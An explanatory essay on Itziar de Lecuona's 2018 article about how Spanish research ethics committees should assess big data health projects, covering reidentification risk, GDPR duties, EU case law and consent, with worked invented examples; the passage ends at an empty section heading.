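# Itziar de Lecuona's 2018 article on how ethics committees should evaluate health research with big data

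## The article, its author and the problem it addresses

Itziar de Lecuona's *Evaluación de los aspectos metodológicos, éticos, legales y sociales de proyectos* (2018) is a three-page article in Spanish on how research ethics committees should judge health research that uses big data. These committees must approve research involving people, their samples or their personal data before it starts. De Lecuona uses "big data" to mean processing large volumes of data with algorithms to find correlations and patterns that allow prediction. Her main claim is that a committee should not approve such a project merely because the participants have consented and the researchers promise to anonymise the data.

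The public health journal *Gaceta Sanitaria* received the manuscript on 18 January 2018, accepted it on 13 February, published it online on 31 May as a "special article" and printed it in the November–December issue. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply on 25 May, after de Lecuona had finished writing, so she could describe what it would require of committees but not how they had coped with it. The article presents an argument followed by recommendations and has no data of its own. De Lecuona was the only author and declared no funding and no conflict of interest.

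De Lecuona has a doctorate in law but works in the Department of Medicine at the University of Barcelona. When she wrote the article, she also belonged to the university's Bioethics and Law Observatory and sat on the research ethics committee of the Hospital Clínic, whose members she thanks at the end of the article. She served on the committee from 2012 to 2020, according to her profile by the UNESCO Chair in Bioethics. In November 2020 she coordinated guidelines for research ethics committees, *Pautes per avaluar projectes de recerca i innovació en salut*, which are longer than the article. She now directs the Observatory, and the UNESCO Chair in Bioethics reported that UNESCO appointed her to the chair on 3 February 2026.

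The committees de Lecuona addresses owe their present role to Spain's Biomedical Research Law, *Ley 14/2007, de 3 de julio, de Investigación biomédica* (2007). Before it, the usual body was the clinical trials committee. Aguado (2022), in *Jornada de los Comités de Ética de la Investigación del SSPA*, a presentation to committees in the Andalusian health service, described the change as a move to research ethics committees whose opinion is mandatory for any study of human beings or their biological material. De Lecuona, citing the same law, adds studies that use personal data. This addition is essential for big data, because a project may recruit no participants and collect no samples, working only with existing files. The committees bring together several disciplines and examine a project's methods as well as its ethics and legality. In her book on the 2007 law, *Los comités de ética como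 mecanismos*, de Lecuona proposed defining them by this mix of disciplines, their independence and their impartiality.

### One patient record in three forms

Much of the argument turns on what it takes to separate a record from the person it describes. The table shows an invented patient.

| Form | The record | Who can connect it to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | Marta Vila Serra, health card number, female, born 14 March 1961, postcode 08015; type 2 diabetes; admitted 3 February 2017 | Anyone who reads it |
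| Pseudonymised | Patient 48213, female, born 14 March 1961, postcode 08015; type 2 diabetes; admitted 3 February 2017 | The hospital, which keeps the list of codes and names; perhaps others, through the remaining details |
| Anonymised | Woman aged 50–59, province of Barcelona; type 2 diabetes; admitted in 2017 | Nobody, by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use |

Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers with codes and keeps the information that links codes to people separate and protected. Anonymisation alters the data so that nobody can identify the people behind them by means reasonably likely to be used. Reidentification is working out whom a record describes after the name and other direct identifiers have been removed. Deleting the code from a pseudonymised record does not make it anonymous if the date of birth, sex and postcode remain, because together they may still identify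 the person.

*Document sobre bioètica i Big Data de salut* (Llàcer, Casado and Buisan, 2015) sets out the understanding on which institutions had relied, that anonymised records no longer contained personal data and so data protection law no longer applied to them. A pseudonymised record, however, remains personal data for the hospital that holds the list of codes.

The GDPR assigns duties over personal data by role. If the hospital decides why and how to process Marta Vila's record, it is the data controller and is legally responsible for the processing. A cloud company that stores the file on the hospital's behalf is a data processor. When processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the controller must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of those risks and of the measures against them. Many institutions must also appoint a data protection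 officer, an independent adviser on data protection. De Lecuona and Villalobos-Quesada, in *European perspectives on big data applied to health*, list the assessment and the officer among the Regulation's new features. Marta Vila's doctors wrote her record to treat her, so a study that draws on it makes secondary use of the data, meaning use for a purpose other than her care.

### Why consent and anonymisation no longer suffice

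De Lecuona begins with the two safeguards that committees were used to checking, the consent form and the promise of anonymity. In practice, each supported the other. If the data would never be traced back to her, a participant could agree to a study without much worry, and a committee could accept a fairly general form. According to de Lecuona, the forms were based on the assumption that the data were anonymous and would remain so.

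Big data undermines the assumption that an anonymous record will stay anonymous. Whether a record is anonymous depends on what other files exist and who can get hold of them, and both can change long after the committee has voted. Llàcer and colleagues gave the example of someone linking a hospital file that contains no names to a census. De Lecuona writes that postcode, date of birth and sex are enough to identify a very high percentage of people. If she is right, researchers who promised lasting anonymity in a consent form promised something they could not control, and the participants who signed it faced a greater risk than the one they accepted. She wants committees to strike references to anonymisation from research protocols and to treat reidentification as their starting point.

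The Spanish abstract refers to "la era de la reidentificación" (the era of reidentification), but the English one mistakenly has "this era of deidentification". Deidentification means removing identifiers, the technique in which de Lecuona has lost confidence. PubMed, the main index of the biomedical literature, lists the article as *Review of the methodological, ethical, legal and social issues of research projects* (2018) and repeats the mistake. Readers can still work out the intended meaning from the rest of the English abstract, which describes the old consent protocols as outdated because they assumed that data would stay anonymous.

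De Lecuona also points out that several parties with different interests share the same datasets in a big data project, and that information the lead researcher finds irrelevant may be exactly what the sponsor wants. The sponsors she considers include banks, philanthropic organisations, and the mobile phone, biotechnology, pharmaceutical and food industries. If a bank paid for a study of diabetes and hospital admissions, the researcher might have no use for the postcodes, but the bank might want them because illness in a neighbourhood could affect who repays a loan. A committee that looked only at the researcher's question would miss this. She therefore warns that a new market in personal health data can be disguised as research. She wants to prevent disproportionate use and the accumulation of data with no clear aim, as well as outright misuse.

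De Lecuona fears stigma and covert discrimination, possibly irreparable and possibly affecting later generations, even where everyone involved means well. This danger does not depend on reidentification, although she treats the two as one problem. The bank in the example could act on a profile of people like Marta Vila without ever learning her name. Llàcer and colleagues had already noted that the analysis that uncovers a medicine's side effects can also produce risk profiles, which an insurer could use to justify refusing a policy. Neither perfect anonymisation nor valid consent would remove the danger, because one person's consent does not protect others who fit the same profile. This is arguably a better reason than reidentification for her refusal to let consent and anonymisation decide the matter, and it would hold even if reidentification were rarer than she supposes.

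De Lecuona writes that ethics committees often receive proposals of doubtful purpose, and she mentions health apps that involve big data. Her claim deserves some weight because she read such proposals as a committee member, but she gives no count and describes no particular case. Her warning is a reason to look closely at sponsors and purposes, though it doesn't show how often commercial projects are presented as research or that most sponsors have something to hide.

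De Lecuona instead asks for a reasoned decision that weighs a project's social impact and is based on transparency and accountability, principles she believes are set out in law but neglected in practice. She still sees a role for consent, but gives clear information priority over what she calls the obsession with informed consent at every moment. Participants should be told that there is a risk of reidentification, and that risk should always be residual.

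### The case for big data

De Lecuona opens with the benefits of big data research. She says it contributes to personalised medicine, shortens the time needed to detect the adverse effects of medicines and makes health systems more effective. She sees mining linked datasets for new treatments as the logical consequence of computerising medical records. She also tells committees not to limit the freedom of research without justification.

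On this point she draws on two debate articles from the same journal. Parra Calderón (2016), in *Big data en sanidad en España*, called for a national strategy and reported that big data methods had already yielded valuable information on adverse drug reactions, especially those caused by specific combinations of medicines. Pérez (2016) was more sceptical in *Peligros del uso de los big data en la investigación en salud*, arguing that data from apps and social networks are convenience samples, which can be biased however large they are. Pérez added that with enough variables some correlations will appear by chance, so researchers still need a hypothesis. De Lecuona takes from Pérez the warning about bias and the need for human review. The warning also gives the committee a reason to examine methods as well as privacy, because a study that can only produce spurious associations exposes people's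 data without producing useful knowledge.

### VISC+ and the Observatory's 2015 document

The suspicion of disguised markets has a local history in VISC+, a plan by the Catalan government's health assessment agency, AQuAS, to make the region's health information available for reuse by researchers and companies. Its sources included the shared medical record of Catalonia, which holds diagnoses, test results, medication and some genetic data. The agency presumed consent, so patients were included unless they opted out. Gené Badia, Gallo de Puelles and de Lecuona (2018), in *Big data y seguridad de la información*, recall that the plan dates from the worst of the economic crisis and that its promoters expected it to bring the health system some 25 million euros. Parra Calderón, writing as the plan was getting under way, called it Spain's first important experience of big data on patients.

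The Observatory's document of January 2015, which Llàcer, Casado and Buisan coordinated, was a response to VISC+. De Lecuona and Pérez are both listed as authors. The group objected that patients had not been told, when the shared record was set up, that their data might be used commercially. They considered the legal basis too weak, since only a government ruling had approved the project, and they noted that its impact on privacy had not been assessed. They were also concerned about the role of a private contractor, which was to receive supposedly anonymised data for a fee and also help to verify the anonymisation. The Bioethics Committee of Catalonia, which de Lecuona joined in the same year, issued a more favourable report.

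In the last of the 2015 document's ten recommendations, the group described ethics committees as the first guarantors of privacy within their field, asked that their members receive technical and legal training, and warned them not to become "mere mechanisms for outside interests". De Lecuona's article can be read as a detailed development of that recommendation, with one change of position. In 2015 the group demanded express consent for new uses of health data but exempted, among others, studies whose data were properly anonymised with no possibility of reidentification, provided that a committee approved. That exemption was hard to reconcile with the group's own statement that anonymisation could no longer be guaranteed to be irreversible. By 2018 de Lecuona no longer offered the exemption for anonymised data.

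In June 2016 the Catalan Parliament urged the government to stop VISC+ and build a public programme that would not turn health data into a commodity. The replacement, PADRIS, remained with AQuAS, but only the health administration and accredited research centres could use the data, and only if an ethics committee accepted their project. De Lecuona and Villalobos-Quesada objected that accredited centres often work with private companies and that large-scale analysis usually depends on private contractors. They also found the agency's consent rules inconsistent. It required explicit consent for genetic data, arguing that they could not be anonymised, but relied on an opt-out for other health data, although by broad consensus no personal health data could be completely anonymised. In a separate Spanish-language chapter, de Lecuona and Villalobos use VISC+ and PADRIS to examine profit-seeking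 presented as innovation and research, which makes the Catalan projects the nearest thing to a worked example behind the 2018 article's warning.

Under PADRIS, every project thus had to pass an ethics committee. In their January 2018 editorial, Gené Badia and colleagues asked whether such committees were prepared to evaluate big data projects properly, and left the question open. *Gaceta Sanitaria* received de Lecuona's manuscript the same month.

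## Judging whether people could be identified again

De Lecuona says the committee should start with the protocol, the researchers' plan for the study. It should check what kinds of data processing the project involves, replace every reference to anonymisation and ask the researchers to explain their safeguards. Data scientists, whom she wants committees to recruit, should analyse how the researchers detach identities from the records and pseudonymise them, and identify weaknesses in the method. The committee should read all this alongside the impact assessment. It should also check that participants are told about the risk of reidentification, which "should always be residual".

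Suppose the protocol for the bank's study of diabetes and hospital admissions says the records will be anonymised, but the procedure it describes only replaces names with codes. The committee would strike out that claim. It would also ask why the study needs the date of birth, sex, postcode and admission date that remain in the file, and who else holds lists with the same details. De Lecuona does not define "residual" or suggest a way to measure the risk, so two committees could apply her criterion to the same file and reach different decisions.

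### Sweeney's study and a later estimate

De Lecuona cites a single American study for her claim that postcode, date of birth and sex identify a very high percentage of people. She doesn't give its figure, or any figure for Spain. In that study, *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney (2000) estimated that 87% of the United States population (216 million of 248 million people) likely had a unique combination of those three details.

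Sweeney used summary tables from the 1990 census, which covered 29,343 ZIP codes (American postcodes) with an average of about 8,500 residents. The tables showed how many residents belonged to each of eight age groups but not when they were born, so she inferred uniqueness from the counts. For each age group in each ZIP code, she compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. For people aged 19 to 24, for example, there were 4,380 combinations (2 sexes × 365 days × 6 years). If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, she counted all of them as likely to be unique, and otherwise she counted none.

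This rule is crude. In a ZIP code with exactly 4,380 residents aged 19 to 24, it counts all of them as unique. But birthdays fall more or less at random, so several people would share some combinations while others went unused, and only about 37% of the residents would be unique.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got lower figures of 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. For the 2000 estimate, he used census counts for each single year of age, assumed that births were spread evenly over the year, and calculated how many people would have a unique combination of details. He could not explain the gap between his result and Sweeney's because he lacked details of her method, though he suspected that the coarser 1990 tables had contributed. Her all-or-nothing rule may also have contributed. Golle's figure is safer to quote, and it still means that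 most Americans are unique on these three details.

Sweeney reported that many American states gave hospital discharge data to researchers or sold them to industry. She estimated that one such file, from Illinois, covered about a million patients a year, and that about 753,000 of them likely each had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth.

### An illustrative calculation for one postcode

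The same arithmetic works for Spain, but the American percentages can't be applied there directly because they depend on how many people share a postcode. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

Suppose 20,000 people live in Marta Vila's postcode, spread evenly over two sexes, 80 birth years and 365 days. There are 2 × 80 × 365 = 58,400 possible combinations of sex and birth date, so any one neighbour has a 1 in 58,400 chance of sharing Marta's. The chance that none of the other 19,999 residents shares it is (1 − 1/58,400)^19,999, or about e^(−20,000/58,400) = 71%. About 14,200 residents would therefore have a unique combination.

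If the hospital removes the day of birth and keeps the month and year, only 2 × 80 × 12 = 1,920 combinations remain, with an average of more than ten people in each. A resident's chance of being unique falls to about 0.003%, so the expected number of unique people in the postcode is 0.6. The table compares these results with the two American estimates.

| Birth detail kept, with sex and postcode | Combinations in the example | Unique people expected among 20,000 | US share unique, 1990 (Sweeney) | US share unique, 2000 (Golle) |
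|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, month and year | 58,400 | about 14,200 | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| Month and year | 1,920 | 0.6 | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Year only | 160 | practically none | 0.04% | 0.2% |

The evidence that de Lecuona cites therefore supports a narrower conclusion than hers. It shows that removing the name from a record does not make it anonymous if it still contains a full date of birth and a postcode, and that researchers can greatly reduce the risk of identification from these details by giving up precision that many studies do not need. A committee could often achieve more by asking researchers to use the year of birth instead of the full date than by correcting the protocol's vocabulary.

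The even spread in the example makes the coarser data look safer than they are. If Golle's 4.2% applied to the postcode, 840 people would be unique by month and year of birth, not fewer than one. In real populations, some areas have few residents, and few people are very old. Among five states for which Sweeney gave figures, the share of people unique by ZIP code, sex, and month and year of birth ranged from 1.4% in Arizona to 18.1% in Iowa. Golle found that the risk from a full date of birth was fairly steady up to the age of 50 and then rose rapidly, and he advised much greater care with elderly people's medical data. This matters for a study of type 2 diabetes, which is most common in later life.

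People who are not unique may still have little protection. Golle found that only 14.8% of Americans were unique by sex, full date of birth and county instead of ZIP code, but 43.6% belonged to a group of five or fewer who shared those details. Somebody who has narrowed a record down to five people may need only one more fact to pick out the right one.

### From a unique record to a named person

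As Sweeney pointed out, putting a name to a unique record still requires linking it to a source that identifies people explicitly, such as an electoral roll. How hard this is depends on who has the file. A university laboratory may have no such source, but the bank in the diabetes example already has its customers' names, birth dates, sexes and addresses. The bank could therefore put names to records much more easily, even though the uniqueness calculation would be the same for both.

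Clinical details can identify people even without a postcode. Sweeney imagined a children's hospital that releases records showing only age and city, with one patient aged 45 among them. Nurses and clerks would remember such an unusual patient, even though thousands of 45-year-olds live in the city. In Marta Vila's record, the admission date could identify her to a neighbour who saw her leave for the hospital on 3 February 2017. A committee will miss this risk if it checks only the demographic columns or relies on a formula based on census counts.

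Sweeney used the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers make their health and genetic profiles public, to test how often unique details lead to a name. Schneier (2013) summarised the results in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*. Sweeney's team reviewed the profiles of 1,130 volunteers, about 579 of whom had given their ZIP code, date of birth and sex. By comparing these details with voter rolls and other public records, the team named 241 of these volunteers, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames and variant first names. *How unique am I?*, a page on AboutMyInfo from Sweeney's laboratory, gives the accuracy as 84–97%.

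The 42% rate is well below both national estimates of uniqueness, as one would expect if some unique people do not appear on any list the researchers can obtain. It is still high for people whose names were not on their profiles. However, anyone could consult those profiles, whereas a hospital that gives a file to one research group under contract exposes its patients' data to far fewer people.

In *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, accepted that Sweeney's work was important but disputed the conclusion many people drew from it, that the results were an indictment of deidentification. The objection has some force against de Lecuona, because the volunteers whom Sweeney named had left details in their profiles that a careful researcher would remove or blur. It has less force for data that researchers cannot blur without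 destroying their value.

Genetic data are the clearest case. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, points out that the genetic information of a participant's relatives can be used to identify the participant, even if a hospital refuses to give the relatives a genomic dataset. A participant therefore cannot control all the information that could identify her.

### Does the word "anonymous" still have a use?

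The GDPR keeps the category of anonymous information, which de Lecuona wants committees to abandon. Under recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, the principles of data protection do not apply to such information, so the Regulation doesn't either, as the law firm SKW Schwarz explains in *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026). The test for whether someone is identifiable covers only means reasonably likely to be used, so a remote theoretical possibility of identifying them does not make data personal.

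A ban on every reference to anonymisation goes further than the law and could lead a committee to mislabel harmless data. A table of yearly diabetes admissions in each province contains no individual records, and normally nobody can trace its totals to a patient. If the protocol had to describe the table as reidentifiable, the researchers would be warning participants about a danger that hardly exists, and perhaps distracting them from the real one in the underlying file. Small numbers are an exception, since neighbours may recognise the patient behind a single admission in a village. The committee therefore needs to look at the table before it decides, rather than rely on a general rule about vocabulary.

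De Lecuona calls the old concepts "completely useless" and says they create false security. This is a fair criticism of how people use the word "anonymised". It often means only that somebody has deleted the names, and a committee that reads it in a protocol may stop asking questions. Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, reports that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over "anonymised" data that were not anonymous. But the fine also shows that the term has a legal meaning that an authority can enforce. That is a reason to make researchers prove that their data are anonymised, rather than forbid them to say so.

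Her own standard also reintroduces anonymity under another name. If the risk of reidentification is truly residual, probably nobody has a reasonably likely means of identifying the participants, which is close to the GDPR's test for anonymity. A better rule would let researchers write "anonymous" only if they explain which details they have removed, who will receive the data, and what other information those recipients could use. The 2020 guidelines she coordinated have softer wording on this point.

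### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

The EU's highest court has since made who receives the data central to this question. The case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular Español, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It then passed some of their pseudonymised comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, that the SRB had not told them about the transfer. The EDPS agreed, but the EU's General Court annulled its decision in 2023.

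On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). It held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in all cases and for every person. Depending on the circumstances, pseudonymisation may effectively prevent anyone except the controller from identifying the people concerned, in which case the data are not personal for anyone else. But the Court judged the duty to inform people from the controller's point of view at the moment of collection, so the SRB had to tell the shareholders and creditors about the transfer whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

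The judgment interpreted the data protection regulation for EU institutions, not the GDPR. However, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, has applied the judgment's reasoning more widely. In July 2026 the Board issued the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The law firm Sidley reports in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the draft treats anonymity as relative, so the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. The draft is meant to replace a 2014 opinion, which was the European authorities' guidance when de Lecuona wrote her article. The public consultation closed on 30 October 2026. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) describes the Board's approach as still cautious.

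On this reasoning, Marta Vila's pseudonymised record might be anonymous for a laboratory with no means of linking it to her, but personal data for the bank, which could look for her among its customers. It remains personal data for the hospital in either case, and if the hospital plans the transfer when it collects her data, it must tell her. The ruling thus supports two parts of de Lecuona's criterion, the demand that researchers explain who could identify people and the priority she gives to informing participants. It counts against the blanket ban, because the data will be anonymous for some recipients. In a project with several partners, the committee has to judge separately whether each partner could identify people.

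### The proposal to change the definition of personal data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. White writes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that under the amendment, data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily be personal. The Commission presented the amendment as a response to the Court's case law on pseudonymised data, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, opposed it. Wiewiórowski said that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

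The member states removed the new definition from a draft in February 2026. In an open letter in March, the D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven countries including Spain, warned that the change would undermine one of the package's main aims. They also wanted to keep a power for the Commission to clarify when pseudonymisation is adequate. The governments were not persuaded, and an April presidency paper, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), proposed instead to move part of recital 26 into the binding text and to ask the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people.

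On 21 October 2026 the governments agreed their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the current definition and, as White reports, adds standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). For now, committees must work with the current definition and the Court's interpretation of it.

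The outcome could affect how protocols are worded, and could also make ethics review depend on a label that de Lecuona distrusts. If the law no longer treated a coded hospital file as personal data when held by the company that received it, the company might argue that its study, which recruited nobody and collected no samples, didn't need a committee's approval.

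## Checking the project's purpose, responsibilities and data handling

A project can protect people's identities well and still have no good reason to use their data. De Lecuona therefore also asks committees to examine the project's purpose, the parties involved and how they handle the data. She spreads these criteria over several paragraphs, so the table arranges them in an order that a committee could follow and adds invented examples of bad answers.

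| Step | What the committee should ask for | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aim | The research question, its scientific basis, the expected benefit and the planned use of the results | "To explore the potential of the data" |
| 2. Parties | Everyone who will have access, including sponsors, contractors and recipients abroad, and what each wants from the data | "The team and its technology partners" |
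| 3. Roles | The name of the data controller and of each data processor | "All partners share responsibility" |
| 4. Data | A reason for each item of data, the place of storage and a deletion date | "Full records, kept for future research" |
| 5. Impact assessment | The risks of this particular project to people's rights, and the safeguards built into it | A security certificate for the company's servers |
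| 6. Data protection officer | The officer's advice and the researchers' response to it | "We have informed the officer" |
| 7. Participants | The information they will receive and a workable way to exercise their rights | "Participants have the rights set out in the GDPR" |

The project's aim comes first because the other answers depend on it. A committee can't tell whether a study needs patients' postcodes, or needs to keep them for ten years, until it knows what the researchers want to find out. If the proposal has no sound scientific basis, the committee can end its review there.

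Step 4 applies the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which limits a project to the data its purpose requires. Step 5 includes what the GDPR calls data protection by design and by default. "By design" means that planners build in safeguards before the project receives any data, and "by default" means that the most protective settings apply unless someone has a reason to change them.

### Who is responsible, and to whom

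De Lecuona refers to the "active responsibility" that the GDPR introduced. By law, this duty falls on the controller, which must follow the data protection principles and be able to show that it does. The controller is normally the hospital or university, not the researcher it employs. Researchers must explain and justify their data handling to the committee, and de Lecuona adds that everyone who handles the data must keep it confidential. The committee's approval does not relieve the controller of its duty.

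If a protocol names only the lead researcher as responsible, a participant who wants her data erased may have to ask someone who has no authority over the hospital's servers and may have changed jobs.

De Lecuona also wants the protocol to explain clearly how participants can exercise their rights. Her list includes the right to be forgotten, meaning the right to have one's data erased, and a right "to" automated decision-making. The second is loosely worded. As the constitutional lawyer Federico de Montalvo Jääskeläinen (2019) explains in *Una reflexión desde la teoría de los derechos fundamentales*, the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects.

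Data portability, the right to obtain one's data in a reusable form and take them elsewhere, is harder to apply. De Lecuona expects it to fit awkwardly into health care and leaves committees to devise "creative solutions" without suggesting any.

### An invented project: patient records and phone locations

A hospital and a phone company want to predict which patients with chronic lung disease will need emergency admission. Under their protocol, the hospital would send the company the records of 30,000 patients. The company would link them to two years of location data on its cloud service and keep the linked file for ten years.

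The protocol contains a good research question about whether patients who start going out less often are more likely to be admitted in the following week. The researchers can test their predictions against later admissions. But the protocol also mentions "developing mobility and health products", with no hypothesis or description of the products. The committee asks the applicants to remove this second aim or submit it as a separate project.

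When the committee asks for a full list of the parties involved, it learns that an analytics firm outside the EU will clean the location data. The hospital must explain why the firm is necessary and what protects the data there. The phone company must also show that it may lawfully release its customers' locations for this study, because the hospital's legal basis for using medical records does not cover location data.

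The protocol describes the company as a processor, which acts on the controller's behalf. But the company would use the linked file to develop its own products, so it would be a controller for that use.

The largest improvement comes at step 4. Recording a patient's location every ten minutes for two years produces about 105,000 readings, which could reveal where the patient lives, works and worships. Answering the research question requires only the weekly total of hours away from home, or 104 figures per patient. The company can calculate these totals itself and keep the raw locations out of the study. The hospital would store the linked file and delete it on a fixed date after checking the results.

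The impact assessment must cover wrong predictions as well as data leaks. A patient who leaves her phone at home will look housebound, and one without a mobile phone won't appear in the data at all. The hospital's data protection officer advises against keeping the file for ten years, so the researchers have to shorten the period or justify it.

Finally, the notice to patients must name both organisations, describe the linkage and give a contact. If the hospital later uses the predictions to decide who receives a home visit, a clinician should make the decision and be free to overrule the score. The committee returns the application with these demands. The revised study would use far less data to answer the same medical question.

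### A real impact assessment from Andalusia

García-León, Villegas-Portero and colleagues (2020) described how they assessed their own project in *La evaluación de impacto en protección de datos en los proyectos*. They planned to use machine learning on Andalusia's Population Health Database to create simulated patients. Researchers could then work with the simulated records and avoid the risk that someone would reidentify real patients in anonymised data. The team cited de Lecuona on this risk.

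The team followed a guide from the Spanish Data Protection Agency, although the agency had not written it for research projects. They first described the data's life cycle, from acquisition through storage and processing to destruction, with the people and technology involved at each stage. They then examined whether the processing was necessary and proportionate. For each activity, they listed threats and rated each threat's probability and impact as negligible, limited, significant or maximum. The assessment ended with conclusions and a plan for supervision by the principal investigator and the data protection officer. The team completed it before applying for a grant and submitted it to the ethics committee.

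Much of the project would satisfy de Lecuona. The data would stay within the Andalusian public health system and move between servers on the regional government's network. The project had no commercial sponsor, and the researchers planned no patents and formally committed to using the data only for the declared purpose. They did not ask patients for consent, arguing that contacting everyone in such a large database would take an effort disproportionate to the privacy risk.

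The risk ratings are less convincing. One threat was unauthorised access, which could cause moral or economic harm. The team rated both its probability and its impact as negligible because of their security measures, and concluded that the inherent risk was low. But by the team's own definition, inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards. They explained that they could not separate it from the residual risk because the safeguards were already in place. Security measures can make unauthorised access less likely, but they don't necessarily reduce the harm to patients whose records are stolen. A committee should also ask for the rating without safeguards, so that it can see how much the low rating depends on them.

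The team named the principal investigator as the controller and the other team members as processors. This is doubtful, since staff who work under an institution's authority are normally part of the controller's organisation. The team also did not set up a procedure for patients to exercise their rights, because it did not know who the patients were. That is a fair reason not to send requests to the researchers, but the health service that supplied the data might still have been able to act on them.

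García-León and colleagues found it easy to describe the life cycle but harder to analyse the risks, and they valued the discussion of necessity and proportionality. They concluded that the context of the processing matters a great deal compared with the characteristics of the data, and that ethics committees should see the assessment before authorising a project. This is one team's account of a low-risk public project, so it offers little evidence of how well the method would work with a commercial partner.

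### Transparency and consent

De Lecuona ranks transparency above the "obsession" with consent, but doesn't say when a committee may waive consent. García López's editorial from Spain's national epidemiology centre, *Ethics in clinical research faces challenges of big data era*, cites three conditions that the international CIOMS guidelines set for a waiver. The research must be unworkable without the waiver, have important social value and pose no more than minimal risk to participants. A committee could add these conditions to De Lecuona's criteria without contradiction.

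De Montalvo Jääskeläinen, who chaired Spain's national bioethics committee at the time, made a more radical case. Under the traditional rule, which he calls the "Helsinki paradigm", researchers who want to reuse health data must either obtain new consent or strictly anonymise the data. He argues that this rule grew out of abuses in experiments on people's bodies, whereas research on records risks only their privacy. He weighs that privacy against the life and health of other patients, and concludes that a limit on it can be proportionate if it is suitable, necessary and leaves the core of the right intact. He believes pseudonymisation achieves this. He also argues from solidarity that people treated at public expense have a moral duty to let their data help others.

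He would require that the data have a lawful origin, that the research be of great importance to public health and that safeguards keep outsiders from learning who the patients are. But he would not relax consent. Broad consent, which covers a whole field of research, could expose people's data on the basis of a form they signed long ago. He also rejects an opt-out, because he thinks that in a nearly universal health system people should not be able to withhold data whose confidentiality is "practically guaranteed".

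That guarantee is the weak point of De Montalvo Jääskeläinen's argument, since he himself quotes the European authorities' 2014 opinion that pseudonymised data are very likely to leave people identifiable. In the phone project, detailed location data could reveal where a patient lives even if a code had replaced her name. His argument is stronger for data like the weekly totals. It is also stronger for public research than for commercial projects, since he reports that patients want control over their data especially when the purpose is commercial.

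He and de Lecuona agree that consent should not decide everything, but she keeps participants' right to control their data at the centre of the review. Her position is safer for a committee that cannot be sure how well pseudonymisation will protect identities. Informing participants is a poor substitute for consent if they can do nothing with the information, so a committee that waives consent should normally ask that they be given a way to object.

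### The 17th additional provision and the Valencia study

Spanish law moved towards de Montalvo Jääskeläinen's position in December 2018, with the 17th additional provision of Organic Law 3/2018 on data protection. The government's bill had no specific rules for health data, but parliament added them under pressure from professional bodies and scientific societies. SESPAS, the Spanish public health society, explained that the provision's first paragraph lists existing laws under which institutions may process health data on grounds other than the patient's consent.

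The second paragraph, on research, allows researchers to reuse patients' data in areas related to the study the patients consented to. It also permits health research with pseudonymised data, which Serrano Pérez (2020), in *El marco jurídico de los datos relativos a la salud*, classes as research without consent, alongside studies in exceptionally serious public health situations. The people who pseudonymise the data and hold the key must be separate from the research team, and the researchers must promise to keep the data confidential and not to attempt reidentification. The same law, in the official gazette's consolidated text (BOE, 2018), exempts such research from the general rule that researchers may consult medical records only in anonymous form.

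A COVID-19 study at La Fe hospital in Valencia relied on this provision. The hospital's ethics committee allowed the study to proceed without patients' consent. In *Developing an interpretable machine learning model for predicting COVID-19 patients deteriorating*, Reina-Reina, Barrera and colleagues (2023) used 8,844 blood samples from 2,935 patients to predict who would need intensive care or die. Their model identified about 78% of the samples from severe cases.

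The study is a good argument for the exception. Of the 534 patients with severe disease, 392 died. If the researchers had needed each patient's own consent afterwards, they would have lost almost three-quarters of the cases they most wanted to predict. Data from the survivors alone could not have shown which blood results preceded death.

The ethics declaration is less satisfactory. The authors justify the lack of consent on the grounds that processing was "anonymised or pseudonymised", without specifying which, although the two have different legal consequences. They also offer other researchers "pseudo-anonymised" data for non-commercial purposes. De Montalvo Jääskeläinen had warned against treating pseudonymisation as a weaker kind of anonymisation. The declaration doesn't mention informing patients or letting them object. A committee using de Lecuona's criteria could have approved the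 same study, but would have asked for both.

Under the European Union's Regulation 2025/327 on the European Health Data Space, patients will soon be able to opt out of secondary use of their data at any time without giving a reason, and to change their minds. Opting out will not affect permits already granted, and member states may make exceptions for certain public bodies and important research. De Montalvo Jääskeläinen opposed this kind of choice. The right to opt out also makes de Lecuona's demand for transparency more important, since people need to know about a use of their data before they can object to it.

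### Where to link and analyse the data

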